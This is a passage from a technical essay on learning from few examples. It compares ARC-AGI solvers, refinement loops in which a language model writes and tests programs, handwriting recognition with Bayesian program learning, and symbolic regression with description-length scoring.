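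For ARC-AGI-1, TRM starts from random weights and trains on the 400 training puzzles, 160 puzzles from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the example pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles. The outputs it must predict stay hidden during training. Each puzzle has its own learned vector, which the network uses to determine which rule to apply.

These 960 puzzles would be too few for ordinary training, so the training set includes up to a thousand rotated, reflected, shifted or recoloured copies of each one. If black stays fixed, there are 362,880 ways to rearrange the other nine colours and eight ways to turn or reflect a grid, so a single puzzle has almost three million variants. TRM also answers many altered copies of each test input, then reverses the changes in its answers and submits the two most frequent.

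Using altered copies of a puzzle builds in prior knowledge, because it assumes that the puzzle stays valid when recoloured or turned on its side, as nearly all ARC puzzles do. Recolouring also eliminates rules that fit only by accident. In the puzzle with grey lines, "c + 5" fits the original digits but fails on most recoloured copies, while a table of colour changes can fit every copy.

TRM scored 45% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 40% on the semi-private set. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 8% on the public set and about 6% on the semi-private set.

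Others have improved on these results. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) presents a simplified network that scored 50.0% and 8.3% with the same training data, altered copies and 100,000 training rounds. It also cites URM, a network with twice as many layers and training rounds, which scored 53.8% and 16.0% with a single attempt per puzzle.

More data can help too. In *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*, Trelis doubled the number of training rounds to 200,000 and added Re-ARC, a set of programs that generate new examples for the original training puzzles. The score on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set rose from about 8% to about 15%. Trelis made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Re-ARC again relies on human knowledge, because somebody had to write a program for each of the 400 training puzzles.

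*ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) treats each puzzle as turning one picture into another and trains a vision network to do this, without any language data. The network has 18 million weights, and *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* notes that its original training also used Re-ARC. A "small network trained from scratch" may therefore have used more data than the phrase suggests.

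### An ordinary Transformer for 67 cents

Mithil Vakde showed in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the recursion isn't essential either. He used a small standard Transformer that reads a puzzle's input as a sequence and predicts its output one cell at a time. Like TRM, it has a learned vector for each puzzle and starts from random weights. It trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the training puzzles and the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles.

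The network scored 44% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, about the same as TRM, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. An earlier version with 28 million weights, which Vakde described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, scored 27.5% after two hours of training that cost about $2. He estimated that this was 333 times cheaper than training TRM. A draft of the later post, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, attributes most of the improvement to more varied data, better shuffling, eight layers instead of four and more modern components. The new version also needed far fewer altered copies of the puzzles.

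Some readers objected that training on the evaluation puzzles is cheating. Vakde, who posts on Hacker News as evilmathkid, replied that the network never trains on the outputs it has to predict. He compared his method to bringing a textbook to an exam and learning the subject there. A contest entry may also train on the hidden puzzles' example pairs, since it receives them with the test inputs. Vakde reckons his training would fit within the 12-hour limit.

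I think the reply answers the charge of cheating, since every program-search solver also uses the examples of the puzzle it is solving. It is less clear how much the result depends on this particular collection of puzzles. Vakde lists it as an advantage of ARC that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. People designed the training puzzles to cover those concepts, so his background data are extremely well chosen, though few. For most real tasks, nobody has prepared such a collection. The network also learns from all the evaluation puzzles together, and it might do worse if they arrived one at a time.

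### Which method needs less?

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on that year's contest, mentions a network with 76 million weights that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That score comes from the semi-private set, so it is stronger evidence than a score on published puzzles. Faisal does not say who built the network or what data it used. If it relied on large numbers of generated puzzles, it is small but not an example of learning from little data.

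The table compares the solvers. A dash means that there is no score to compare here.

| Solver | Weights | Background data | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation | Hidden puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber | None | None | – | – | 21% (ARC-AGI-1, private), 1.6% (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) |
| AlexNot | None | None | – | 13.33% | – |
| Joffe and Eliasmith's solver (2026) | Small networks | Little | 3.5% | – | – |
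| CompressARC | 76,000 | None | 20% | About 4% | – |
| TRM | 7 million | About 1,000 puzzles, with up to 1,000 copies of each | 45% | 8% | 40% (ARC-AGI-1, semi-private), about 6% (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) |
| Vakde's Transformer | Tens of millions or fewer | About 1,000 puzzles, with fewer copies | 44% | 7% | – |
| Unnamed network | 76 million | Unknown | – | – | 35.69% (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) |

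Methods other than symbolic ones can evidently learn from little data too. CompressARC uses the same examples as a program searcher, about three per puzzle, and no background data. It solved 80 of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, while the best symbolic searcher in Batorski and colleagues' comparison solved 26. TRM and Vakde's Transformer did better still with about a thousand puzzles, or a few thousand grid pairs.

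AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the 4% to 8% that CompressARC, TRM and Vakde's Transformer scored on the same public set, and it used far less computation than any of them. URM's 16.0% and Trelis's 15% show that a small network can catch up with more training. These scores partly reflect what each solver was given, which was good hand-written knowledge for AlexNot and well-chosen puzzles and altered copies of them for the networks.

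None of the small solvers matched the best pretrained systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a pretrained language model with 176 billion weights that runs within the contest's limits and solves the puzzles by writing and testing programs. It scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard where the 76-million-weight network scored 35.69%. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on the private set.

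## What changes when a language model proposes the programs?

Frieder's contest entry solves puzzles with a loop that many systems now use. A language model receives a puzzle's example pairs and writes a program that might turn each input into its output. The system runs the program on every example input and compares the results with the correct outputs. If all the cells match, it runs the program on the test input and submits the result. Otherwise, it gives the model the faulty output, and the model revises the program or writes a new one.

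For example, the program for the grey-line puzzle whose table has no entry for yellow gets cells wrong only in the region with a yellow centre. A model that is told this has to add only one entry, instead of writing the whole program again and perhaps making a different mistake.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls this a refinement loop and describes it as the defining theme of that year's contest. The idea is slightly older. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each puzzle, without first training it on ARC. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that he scored 42% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. Icecuber's hand-written search scored 39% on the same puzzles, but its author had looked at them while designing it.

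### How many tries does it take?

Let p be the probability that a program written by the model is right. The first try always has to be made. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the search is back where it started. The expected number of tries, E, therefore satisfies

```
E = 1 + (1 − p) × E,    which gives    E = 1/p
```

A model that writes the right program in 2% of its attempts needs 50 attempts on average, and about 150 for a 95% chance of success.

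Random sampling from the 16-symbol list language would need about 4.5 quadrillion tries to find the 52-bit doubling program. If a language model has a one in 50 chance of proposing that program, the program is effectively 5.6 bits long. Adding the symbol D to the language shortened one rule in advance. A language model assigns probabilities after seeing the examples, so it can make a different rule "short" for every task.

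Each try takes longer with a language model, however. A processor core can run perhaps a million tiny list programs in a second, while a language model may take a second to write one. At those speeds, random sampling would need about 140 years to find the doubling program, and the model would need less than a minute. But random sampling would find a three-symbol program in about four milliseconds, before the model had finished its first attempt, so ordinary search is still the better choice for short programs. This helps to explain why cvc5 was so much faster than GPT-5 on the problems that both could solve.

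The formula also implies that the method fails if p is zero, no matter how many tries it gets. Dividing the time equally between the model and ordinary enumeration protects against this, because the search then takes at most twice as long as the faster of the two would take alone.

The loop stops when a program fits the examples, but that program may still be wrong. If each program the model writes has probability p of being right and probability f of fitting the examples but being wrong, the first program to fit is right with probability p / (p + f). Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the fitting programs in one of their experiments gave a wrong answer on the test input. On about half of the puzzles where this happened, most of the fitting programs gave the right answer, so a majority vote would have corrected the error.

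Feedback changes p from one try to the next. Repairing a failed program makes sense when the repair is more likely to succeed than a fresh start, as with the missing yellow entry. But a program based on the wrong idea can keep failing however many times it is repaired. Running several independent attempts limits how many tries are lost to one wrong idea, and Frieder's agents do this by working in separate workspaces.

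### Sixteen million edits against fifteen guesses

It is hard to measure how much search a language model saves on whole puzzles, because nobody can list all the possible programs for comparison. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies a smaller problem where this is possible. It aims to explain the mistakes people make on ARC, using answers from more than 1,700 people to the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

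The 400 training puzzles already had correct programs, which people had written in a DSL for grids. LeGris and colleagues assumed that a wrong answer often comes from a rule close to the right one, so they looked for small edits to these programs that would make them produce exactly the grid somebody had submitted.

First they tried every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million edits in all. These reproduced 25.8% of the 3,485 wrong answers. Then they gave a language model the correct program and the wrong answer, had it propose small sets of line edits, and kept only the programs whose output matched the wrong answer in every cell. These programs reproduced 52.5% of the wrong answers to the training puzzles.

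Part of the gain comes from changing several lines at once. The programs that matched people's answers were on average 2.84 line edits away from the correct ones. Sixteen million single edits come to about 40,000 per puzzle, so each puzzle would have roughly 800 million pairs of edits and ten trillion sets of three, which is too many to search exhaustively.

The model also chose its edits well. With 15 proposals per wrong answer, it recovered 89% of what the exhaustive search had found. There were about nine wrong answers per puzzle, so the model made around 130 proposals for each puzzle. The exhaustive search needs to run only once per puzzle, however many wrong answers there are to explain, but it made 40,000 proposals.

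This is much easier than solving a puzzle, because the model is given a correct program and the output it has to reach, and a solver has neither. The experiment therefore shows how good a model's guesses can be when the answer is close to a program it already has, not how often it finds a rule from scratch.

The reconstructed programs also show why it is useful to run a program on the examples. Only 1.7% of the wrong answers that LeGris and colleagues could explain came from programs that fit every example, and these were valid alternative rules. The other programs each failed on at least one example, so running them would have exposed the error. About 21% fit some of the examples but not all. On the training puzzles, 41% of these partly successful rules fit the examples at the top of the screen, which suggests that people often settle on a rule early and don't check it against the rest.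 The programs behind people's errors also tended to be simpler than the correct ones. In one puzzle, the correct rule chooses among eight rotations and reflections, but some people apparently used one fixed reflection.

### One network, trained both ways

A language model can read the examples and write the test output directly, without writing a program. Researchers call this transduction. In induction, a system first finds a rule and then applies it. Induction performed clearly better in Devlin and colleagues' comparison on spreadsheet tasks, but Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on ARC and got a different result.

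Li and colleagues took Llama 3.1, a pretrained model with eight billion weights, and trained one copy to write Python programs and another to write output grids, using the same puzzles for both. To make enough puzzles, they wrote 100 "seed" programs by hand, each solving one ARC training puzzle. A seed has a description in English, a function that turns an input grid into the output, and a second function that generates random input grids. Each seed has its own generator because a good input for one rule is rarely a good input for another. For example, a rule about finding the way out of a maze needs grids that contain mazes.

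A larger language model then mixed and altered the descriptions to create new puzzles. It wrote both functions for each puzzle, using similar seeds as examples, and running the functions produced the grids. Li and colleagues later added 60 more seeds for training puzzles that their networks did poorly on.

For each test puzzle, the program-writing network produced thousands of programs, and a computer discarded those that failed on the examples. The combined system used this network's answer if any program fit the examples, and otherwise used the grid that the other network predicted. The table gives the share of the 400 public evaluation puzzles that each system solved, with two attempts allowed.

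| Training puzzles | Programs tried per puzzle | Writes programs | Predicts grids | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, invented by GPT-4o-mini | 2,048 | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000, with descriptions by GPT-4 | 2,048 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| 200,000, from 160 seeds | 10,000 | 30.5% | 29.8% | 43.3% |
| 400,000, from several sources | 20,000 | 38.0% | 39.3% | 54.4% |

In the last two rows, the grid-predicting network also used test-time training, meaning it adjusted its weights on each puzzle's examples before answering. Without this, it solved 29.1% of puzzles in the last row instead of 39.3%.

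The two networks were about equally good but solved different puzzles. In the last row their scores add up to about 77%, while the combined system solved 54.4%, so the networks can have solved at most 23% of the puzzles in common. Each must have solved at least 15% that the other missed. Random starting points don't explain the difference, because when Li and colleagues trained many copies from different ones, copies that wrote programs tended to solve the same puzzles as one another, and so did copies that predicted grids.

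The program-writing network did better at counting, exact calculation and puzzles that combine several ideas. The other network was better at visual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical, which are easy to make roughly but awkward to define in code. Devlin and colleagues probably got a more one-sided result because editing a spreadsheet involves few such judgements.

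The combined system came close to the average person's score of 60.2% in the data Li and colleagues used, though the best people scored about 98%. It did better than people on the fifth of the puzzles that people found hardest, and worse on the fifth they found easiest. The networks had learned from short Python programs, and a rule that is short to write in Python is not always obvious to a person.

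Generating more puzzles kept improving the results, whereas increasing the number of seeds from 25 to 100 made little difference. Better descriptions also helped, especially with program writing. People therefore had to write only 160 programs and a library of helper functions. Larger models, themselves trained on huge amounts of text, used these to generate 400,000 puzzles.

### New combinations of familiar steps

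Li and colleagues could not tell how closely their invented puzzles resembled the test puzzles. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) controlled the resemblance by training networks on 14 tasks and testing them on seven others that combined the same operations, such as recolouring, flipping and shifting, in new ways. Some of the new tasks needed much longer programs than any in training.

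Ouellette's own system, GridCoder 2, proposes programs with a small Transformer trained from scratch on 200,000 examples. The programs are written in a DSL of 34 primitives. The network gets feedback earlier than in the systems above, because GridCoder 2 runs each instruction as soon as it is written and feeds back the result before the network proposes the next one. For a program that turns every coloured cell red, for example, the network receives the result of testing which cells are black before it proposes the step that picks black or red for each cell. A tree search keeps track of the alternatives and continues with the most probable.

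The main competitor was Omni-ARC, which came second in the 2024 contest by training a language model further on each test puzzle and having it predict the grid. Ouellette trained Omni-ARC's network from scratch on the same 14 tasks, so that it could not draw on pretraining. GridCoder 2 did better on the new combinations than every other method in the comparison, including this version of Omni-ARC.

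One of the others was an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, in which a pretrained language model keeps revising a program to raise its score. On one task it found the required colour change for the coloured cells at once, but never found that they then had to move to the right. The limit of three minutes per task allowed only a limited number of proposals. GridCoder 2's network is far smaller and has no knowledge of anything beyond these grids, but its programming language contains the right operations, and the network runs fast enough to make many proposals in three minutes.

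From a further experiment, Ouellette concludes that training on the test puzzle mostly helps a pretrained model use what it has already learned, and does little to help it combine operations in new ways. The evidence is narrow, since there were only seven new tasks. The scoring also favoured program search. A program counted as correct if it turned the given input into the given output, while Omni-ARC had to predict an output it had not received. Ouellette chose examples that left little doubt about the rule, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

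### From 24% to 91% in a year

Case and Danger describe NVARC, which won the 2025 ARC contest, as purely neural, and it did not depend on program search. It trained on hundreds of thousands of generated puzzles and scored 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize puts the cost of running the leading entries at 20 cents per puzzle.

Case and Danger's solver, AlexNot, is fast enough to run alongside NVARC, and the combination scored 31.53% on the semi-private set. Alone, AlexNot had scored 13.33% on the public puzzles and NVARC about 24% on a third set. If both systems had kept those scores and never solved the same puzzle, together they would have reached about 37%. The results fit Li and colleagues' finding that the two approaches solve partly different puzzles, but because the three scores come from different sets, it's unclear exactly how much AlexNot added.

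SOAR, which won that year's second prize for papers, uses a language model to search for programs and then trains the model further on records of those searches. It solved up to 52% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

The 2026 entries could use much stronger language models, but the contest's hardware limited how often. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates the token limit for one of these models, Qwen3.8-27B. The model produces about 490 tokens per second on the contest machine, or 21 million in 12 hours. Divided among about 340 test grids, that is 62,000 tokens each, enough for only one long attempt.

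An entry must therefore choose between many quick programs and one that follows long reasoning. A hundred 500-token programs, each with a 0.5% chance of success, would together solve a puzzle 39% of the time. One attempt with 50,000 tokens of reasoning uses the same token budget and is better if its chance of success is above 39%.

Frieder's system fits a much larger model, with 176 billion weights, into the same machine. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 352 gigabytes, but the four graphics processors have 96 gigabytes in total. At three bits per weight, it would take up 66 gigabytes. Frieder compressed the main part of the network to that precision and removed some of its components. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test programs, then another stage inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids.

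Frieder attributes the system's 87.22% on the public leaderboard to many design and training choices together rather than to any single one. The score is good evidence that writing and testing programs can reach this level, but it doesn't show how well the same model would have done by predicting grids directly.

Faisal reports that four teams scored above the contest's Grand Prize threshold of 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25%. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's system works, so his score can't be credited to program writing or to direct prediction.

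### What the largest models score and cost

Commercial models don't have to fit into the contest machine. A selection from ARC Prize's results on the semi-private puzzles shows how far they have come:

| Model | Tested in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% |
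| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 14 August | 87.5% | 42.4% |

The best models score far above the 60% that people average on ARC-AGI-2. The scores don't show whether a model wrote down a rule and checked it or produced the output grid directly.

The cost per puzzle has fallen quickly. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 cost about $12, mainly because it made far fewer attempts in parallel. In the formula, p went up and the number of tries went down. The contest entries are cheaper still. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives their budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each.

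At the bottom of the price range, *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its lowest setting, scored 34.2% on ARC-AGI-1 for four cents a puzzle. OpenAI then cut the price by 80%. The paper's own system, which answers without writing a program, scored 29.5% on the public evaluation set for less than a tenth of a cent a puzzle, about a 57th of Luna's original cost.

### Writing down the rules of a game

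ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed moves. The score compares the number of moves the player makes with the number that people needed on their first try.

In a game, the loop has to collect its own examples, because each move produces a new one. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a system in which a language model writes the rules of the game as a program. Schema checks the program against everything that has happened so far, has the model revise it when a prediction fails, and uses it to plan moves.

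With GPT-5.6 Sol as its language model, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games. The same model scored 13.33% without Schema, so the difference comes from the procedure around the model. Zeng and colleagues reran the games with poor results on a higher setting and kept the better score, which raises Schema's score somewhat but can hardly account for the 82-point gap. They developed Schema while the games were public, so a hidden set would be a stricter test.

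Later models do some of this without such a system. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned a game's mechanics into logical rules and invented a shorthand, a small domain-specific language, to track the game and plan its moves. In September it scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, for about $19,000 in total, when it could carry its private reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7%, for $26,000, when it could keep only the notes it chose to write.

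In that second set-up, GPT-6 Astra on medium effort scored 38.6% and cost about $48,000 to run on the games, nearly twice as much as on maximum effort, because it needed many more moves. Spending more on each proposal can therefore lower the total cost if fewer proposals are needed.

### What stands behind each proposal

A system that runs this loop gets no more task examples than icecuber's program did, usually two to five pairs, but it needs less built-in knowledge than earlier program searchers. Li and colleagues let their network write any Python program, while Gulwani had to leave useful operations out of his language to keep the search fast. A good proposer makes it practical to search a large language because it skips most of the programs the language can express.

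Program search with a language model now depends on large amounts of background data. An ARC puzzle with three pairs of 15-by-15 grids contains 1,350 coloured cells, whereas the Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens before receiving their first puzzle. Li and colleagues chose a Llama 3 model partly because its pretraining included source code, so it could already write Python. GPT-4, which had its own pretraining, supplied the descriptions used to generate most of the practice puzzles.

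GridCoder 2 shows that the proposer doesn't have to be a large pretrained model. But Ouellette's network could propose only programs made from a few dozen operations, which people had chosen to suit the tasks. To cover a wider range of tasks, a system needs either more of this hand-written knowledge or more data.

Chollet and colleagues conclude from the 2025 results that current reasoning systems are still limited by how well their training covers the knowledge a task requires. In the simplest case, a model has memorised the puzzles themselves. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq, a company that builds refinement loops around other firms' models, found that many of those models did significantly worse on the semi-private puzzles than on the public ones. The likely reason is that public puzzles had ended up in their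 training data.

Hidden puzzles prevent this kind of memorisation, but a model can still practise on puzzles of the same type, which Chollet had wanted to make impossible. The training data for *BDH-CQ*, for example, include Li and colleagues' 200,000 generated puzzles, Re-ARC and a collection called ARC-GEN100K.

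## Does program search work on images, noisy data and everyday concepts?

In an ARC puzzle, the right program reproduces every cell exactly. But two people's drawings of the same letter differ in hundreds of pixels, and laboratory readings don't fit a formula perfectly. A search that accepts only exact matches would reject the right program along with the wrong ones, so it needs a way to score programs that allows some mismatch.

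### Characters as pen strokes

Program search on images has had its clearest success in recognising handwritten characters. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum released the Omniglot test in 2015 and reviewed the early work on it in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019). The collection has characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. The learner receives one picture of a character from an alphabet new to it and has to find the same character among 20 other pictures. Random guessing is wrong 95% of the time.

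Their own entry, Bayesian program learning (BPL), represents a character as a program that draws it. For a capital T, the program might be:

```
number of strokes: 2
stroke 1: a straight piece going right
stroke 2: a straight piece going down,
          starting halfway along stroke 1
```

The program varies the shape, size and position of the pieces slightly on every run, so each T it draws is different.

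Lake and colleagues built part of BPL's prior by hand, specifying that characters consist of strokes, that strokes consist of smaller pieces, and that a new stroke may start on an earlier one. BPL learned the rest from about 19,000 drawings of 964 background characters in 30 alphabets, along with recordings of the pen's movements. From these it estimated, for example, how many strokes characters tend to have and which pieces are common.

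For a new character, BPL has only the picture. It traces the lines to propose several programs for drawing them, then adjusts the most promising ones. It scores the programs using Bayesian probability, so a picture that differs slightly from a program's usual drawing is only a little less probable. This lets BPL handle untidy handwriting. It then chooses the pair of pictures that one program is most likely to have produced.

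The table gives the share of wrong answers on characters from the same alphabet, which is the original and harder form of the test.

| Learner | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets | 30 alphabets, plus altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | At most 4.5% | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | About 4.2% | – |
| Simple convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% | – |
| Siamese network (2015) | – | – | 8.0% |
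| Prototypical network (2017) | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator (2017) | – | – | 1.5% |

The figure for people is an upper limit because they answered quickly and had no reward for correct answers. They had also practised reading and writing for years, though usually in only one or a few alphabets.

BPL performed almost as well when Lake and colleagues cut its background data to five alphabets, but the prototypical network's errors more than doubled. That network is trained on many small classification tests, a form of meta-learning. It improved greatly when the researchers expanded its background set from 964 characters to 3,856 by rotating the characters and treating the results as new ones.

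The attentive recurrent comparator, a network that looks back and forth between two pictures, beat BPL with the help of rotated characters and randomly stretched and shifted pictures. *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017), which introduced it, points out that BPL also had help, from recorded pen strokes. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that BPL had held the record for training without altered copies of the pictures, and presents a network that compares two pictures part by part and beat that record. Networks eventually beat BPL on classification, but doing so on the original data took six years and new designs.

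BPL can also draw new examples of a character, which a classifier can't do. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes how BPL finds a program for a picture of the character and runs it again. Lake and colleagues asked judges to tell these drawings from people's. The judges were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance.

Handwriting suits program search unusually well because a short sequence of pen movements produced each picture. Lake and colleagues could therefore write a programming language that matches this process.

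### Finding a formula for measurements

Messy physical data may also follow a short law. Symbolic regression is program search over formulas. It combines variables and constants using operations such as multiplication or sine, and a numerical method adjusts each candidate's constants to fit the measurements.

Suppose a stone has fallen 5, 20, 45 and 80 metres after one, two, three and four seconds. Symbolic regression would find the formula 5t², which predicts 320 metres after eight seconds.

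Boosted trees, a popular method for tables of numbers, add up many small decision trees. Each tree splits the inputs at certain thresholds and returns a fixed number for each range. The prediction stays the same beyond the last threshold, so the model would still predict about 80 metres after eight seconds. The most common kind of neural network computes a curve made of straight segments. If the segments join the four measurements and the last one continues, the network predicts 220 metres. With enough readings between one and four seconds, all three methods would be accurate in that range.

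*Complex Equation Learner* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which flexible models can have low error within the training range but typically fail outside it, while the correct formula should hold both inside and outside that range. It also cites studies showing that the usual tests can overstate how well symbolic regression discovers scientific laws, partly because the tests sample data in simplified ways.

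*Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) tested several formula searchers, and neural networks trained on the same problems, on inputs up to twice as large as those in training. Each test set had 10,000 points. On one problem, a widely used search tool called PySR found

```
exp(1.2 x₃) + sin(x₀ + x₁x₂)
```

and the paper's own method, SeTGAP, found

```
0.999 exp(1.2 x₃) − sin(x₀ + x₁x₂ + 9.42)
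```

These are practically the same function because 9.42 is close to 3π and shifting a sine by 3π reverses its sign. So both formulas would keep working far outside the training range.

A searcher can do well outside that range without finding the right formula. On another problem, the true rule was x⁴/(1 + x⁴) + y⁴/(1 + y⁴), and SeTGAP came very close to it. PySR found tanh(cosh(x) − 1.04) in place of the first term, which gives 0.46 instead of 0.50 at x = 1, and 0.99 instead of 0.94 at x = 2. Both expressions level off at 1, so the error almost disappears for larger inputs. TaylorGP returned the number 2, which the true rule approaches when x and y are both large, so it would score very well on a test that used only large inputs.

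A formula can also make very inaccurate predictions outside the training range, for instance if it contains an exponential term that the data don't justify. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) studies ways to make evolved formulas more reliable there.

### One wrong data point

A single mistake is enough to defeat a search for an exact fit. Take the language with x, 1, 2, + and × again, and the rule 2x + 1. Someone supplies eight examples but types 31 instead of 13 for the sixth:

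```
x        1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
output   3   5   7   9  11  31  15  17
```

No program in this language fits all eight examples, because adding and multiplying positive numbers can't make the output fall when x rises, and here it falls from 31 to 15. A search that accepts only exact fits would therefore run forever.

Adding subtraction and division to the language makes things worse in a different way, because now this program fits:

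```
2x + 1 + (3/40)(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4)(x−5)(x−7)(x−8)
```

For x = 9 it returns 1,027 instead of 19.

Under a description-length score, the rule still scores best despite the mistake. In the language with five symbols, each symbol takes about 2.3 bits, so the five-symbol rule "(x + x) + 1" takes about 12 bits. Correcting the sixth output takes three bits to identify which of the eight examples is wrong and, if outputs can be anything up to 127, seven bits for its value. The total is about 22 bits, compared with 56 for storing all eight outputs. Every program with fewer than five symbols gets at least seven of the eight outputs wrong, so correcting it would take far more than 22 bits.

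The repair depends on having enough examples. If the searcher had only one correct example and the wrong one, storing both outputs would take 14 bits, while the rule and a correction would take nearly 20, so it would store the outputs and learn nothing. With three examples, one of them wrong, the rule and a correction are shorter than the stored outputs by less than a bit. Tolerating errors therefore requires more examples, which reduces the saving in task examples that makes program search attractive.

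Scientific measurements are usually all slightly wrong, so the score includes the bits needed to record the size of each error instead of a list of exceptions. If an extra term in a formula reduces the typical error by a tenth, it saves about 0.15 bits per reading. A term that takes 15 bits to write down therefore isn't worth adding for 20 readings, where it saves only 3 bits, but is for 1,000, where it saves 150. The searcher accepts a more complicated formula only when there is enough data to support it.

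### Equations from real data

Case and Danger applied this approach to measurements taken over time. AlexNot-ODE, a version of their ARC solver, searches for differential equations, which describe how fast something changes given its current state. A cup of coffee, for example, cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's. That rule has only two constants, which together with the starting temperature determine the whole cooling curve.

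AlexNot-ODE recovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business, using sparse and noisy measurements. This is good evidence that a search guided by a compression-based score can find a law in imperfect data. But recovering a known equation is easier than discovering a new one, because the search's designers already know which operations the answer will need.

Researchers at Oxford have applied equation discovery to a problem whose answer was not known in advance. MacLeod reports in *Using AI-Discovered Equations to Study Climate Variability* that they derived three simple equations directly from observations, describing how the North Atlantic Ocean, the atmosphere and rainfall affect one another over decades. The historical record contains few repetitions of such slow changes, so it will be hard to test how well the equations predict new ones.

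Program search can also look for a whole simulation program. *Programmatic Discovery of Physical Dynamics* (Druga, 2026) presents AutoSim, in which AI coding agents write a simulation, run it, compare it with measurements and revise it. AutoSim had the lowest median error at the end of its predictions on 9 of 20 physical datasets, and another learned method matched or beat it on the other 11. Druga inspected three of the programs by hand and could identify the physical terms in each. The coding agents had already been trained on a great deal of text and code, much of it probably about physics, so AutoSim does not show that program search can find such simulations without background data.

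Thirteen scientists Druga interviewed said that accuracy wasn't enough for them to trust such a program. They also wanted to check that it was physically plausible and to test it on independent data.

Neural networks can also model change over time. A neural differential equation uses a network instead of a formula to calculate the rate of change. *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have done little to evaluate these networks on noisy or real-world data, so it is too early to say how much worse they perform than formulas on such data.

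### Is there a short program for "cat"?

A falling stone and a handwritten letter have short descriptions, but nobody has found one for a cat. "Four legs, fur and pointed ears" also describes a fox, and it fails for a cat curled up with its legs hidden. Every correction makes the definition longer, and words like "fur" must themselves be defined by pixel brightness.

Judging someone's tone is similar. "Thanks a lot" can be grateful or sarcastic, depending on what the other person has just done, so a rule for telling which would have to cover an enormous number of situations.

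For the 52-bit doubling rule, the weighted Occam bound gave a sample size of 390 examples, or about seven per bit. If the shortest accurate program for recognising cats is a million bits long, the same bound gives about seven million examples. A trained network is also a program, and if its compressed file were about a million bits long, the bound would give the same number. Program search would then have no advantage in data, and finding the program by Levin search would take about 2^1,000,000 steps, whereas network training can find very long programs because it adjusts them gradually.

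We can't prove that there is no short program for recognising cats, because no general method finds the shortest program for every task. One candidate is short code that trains a network on labelled photographs, but it can't recognise cats without those photographs, so it needs as much data as the network.

Mell and colleagues measured how well a short definition can do, which is rarely done. Their method can prove that a program is the best one within a size limit, so a poor score can't be due to a failed search. They used it to search for a short program that labels the frames in which mice are sniffing, given 100 video clips of two mice. A network had already extracted the positions of the mice from each clip, and the program could use features such as the distance between them.

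The best program had an F1 score of 0.53, out of a maximum of 1. A program would get this score if, for example, 53% of the frames it flagged showed sniffing and it flagged 53% of all sniffing frames. Mell and colleagues calculated the score on the clips they used for the search, so the program would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

A larger program or better features might help, but no short program in this language describes sniffing well. The 100 clips also contain more information than 100 single labels would, because a person had labelled all 100 frames in each clip, 10,000 in total.

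### Letting networks do the looking

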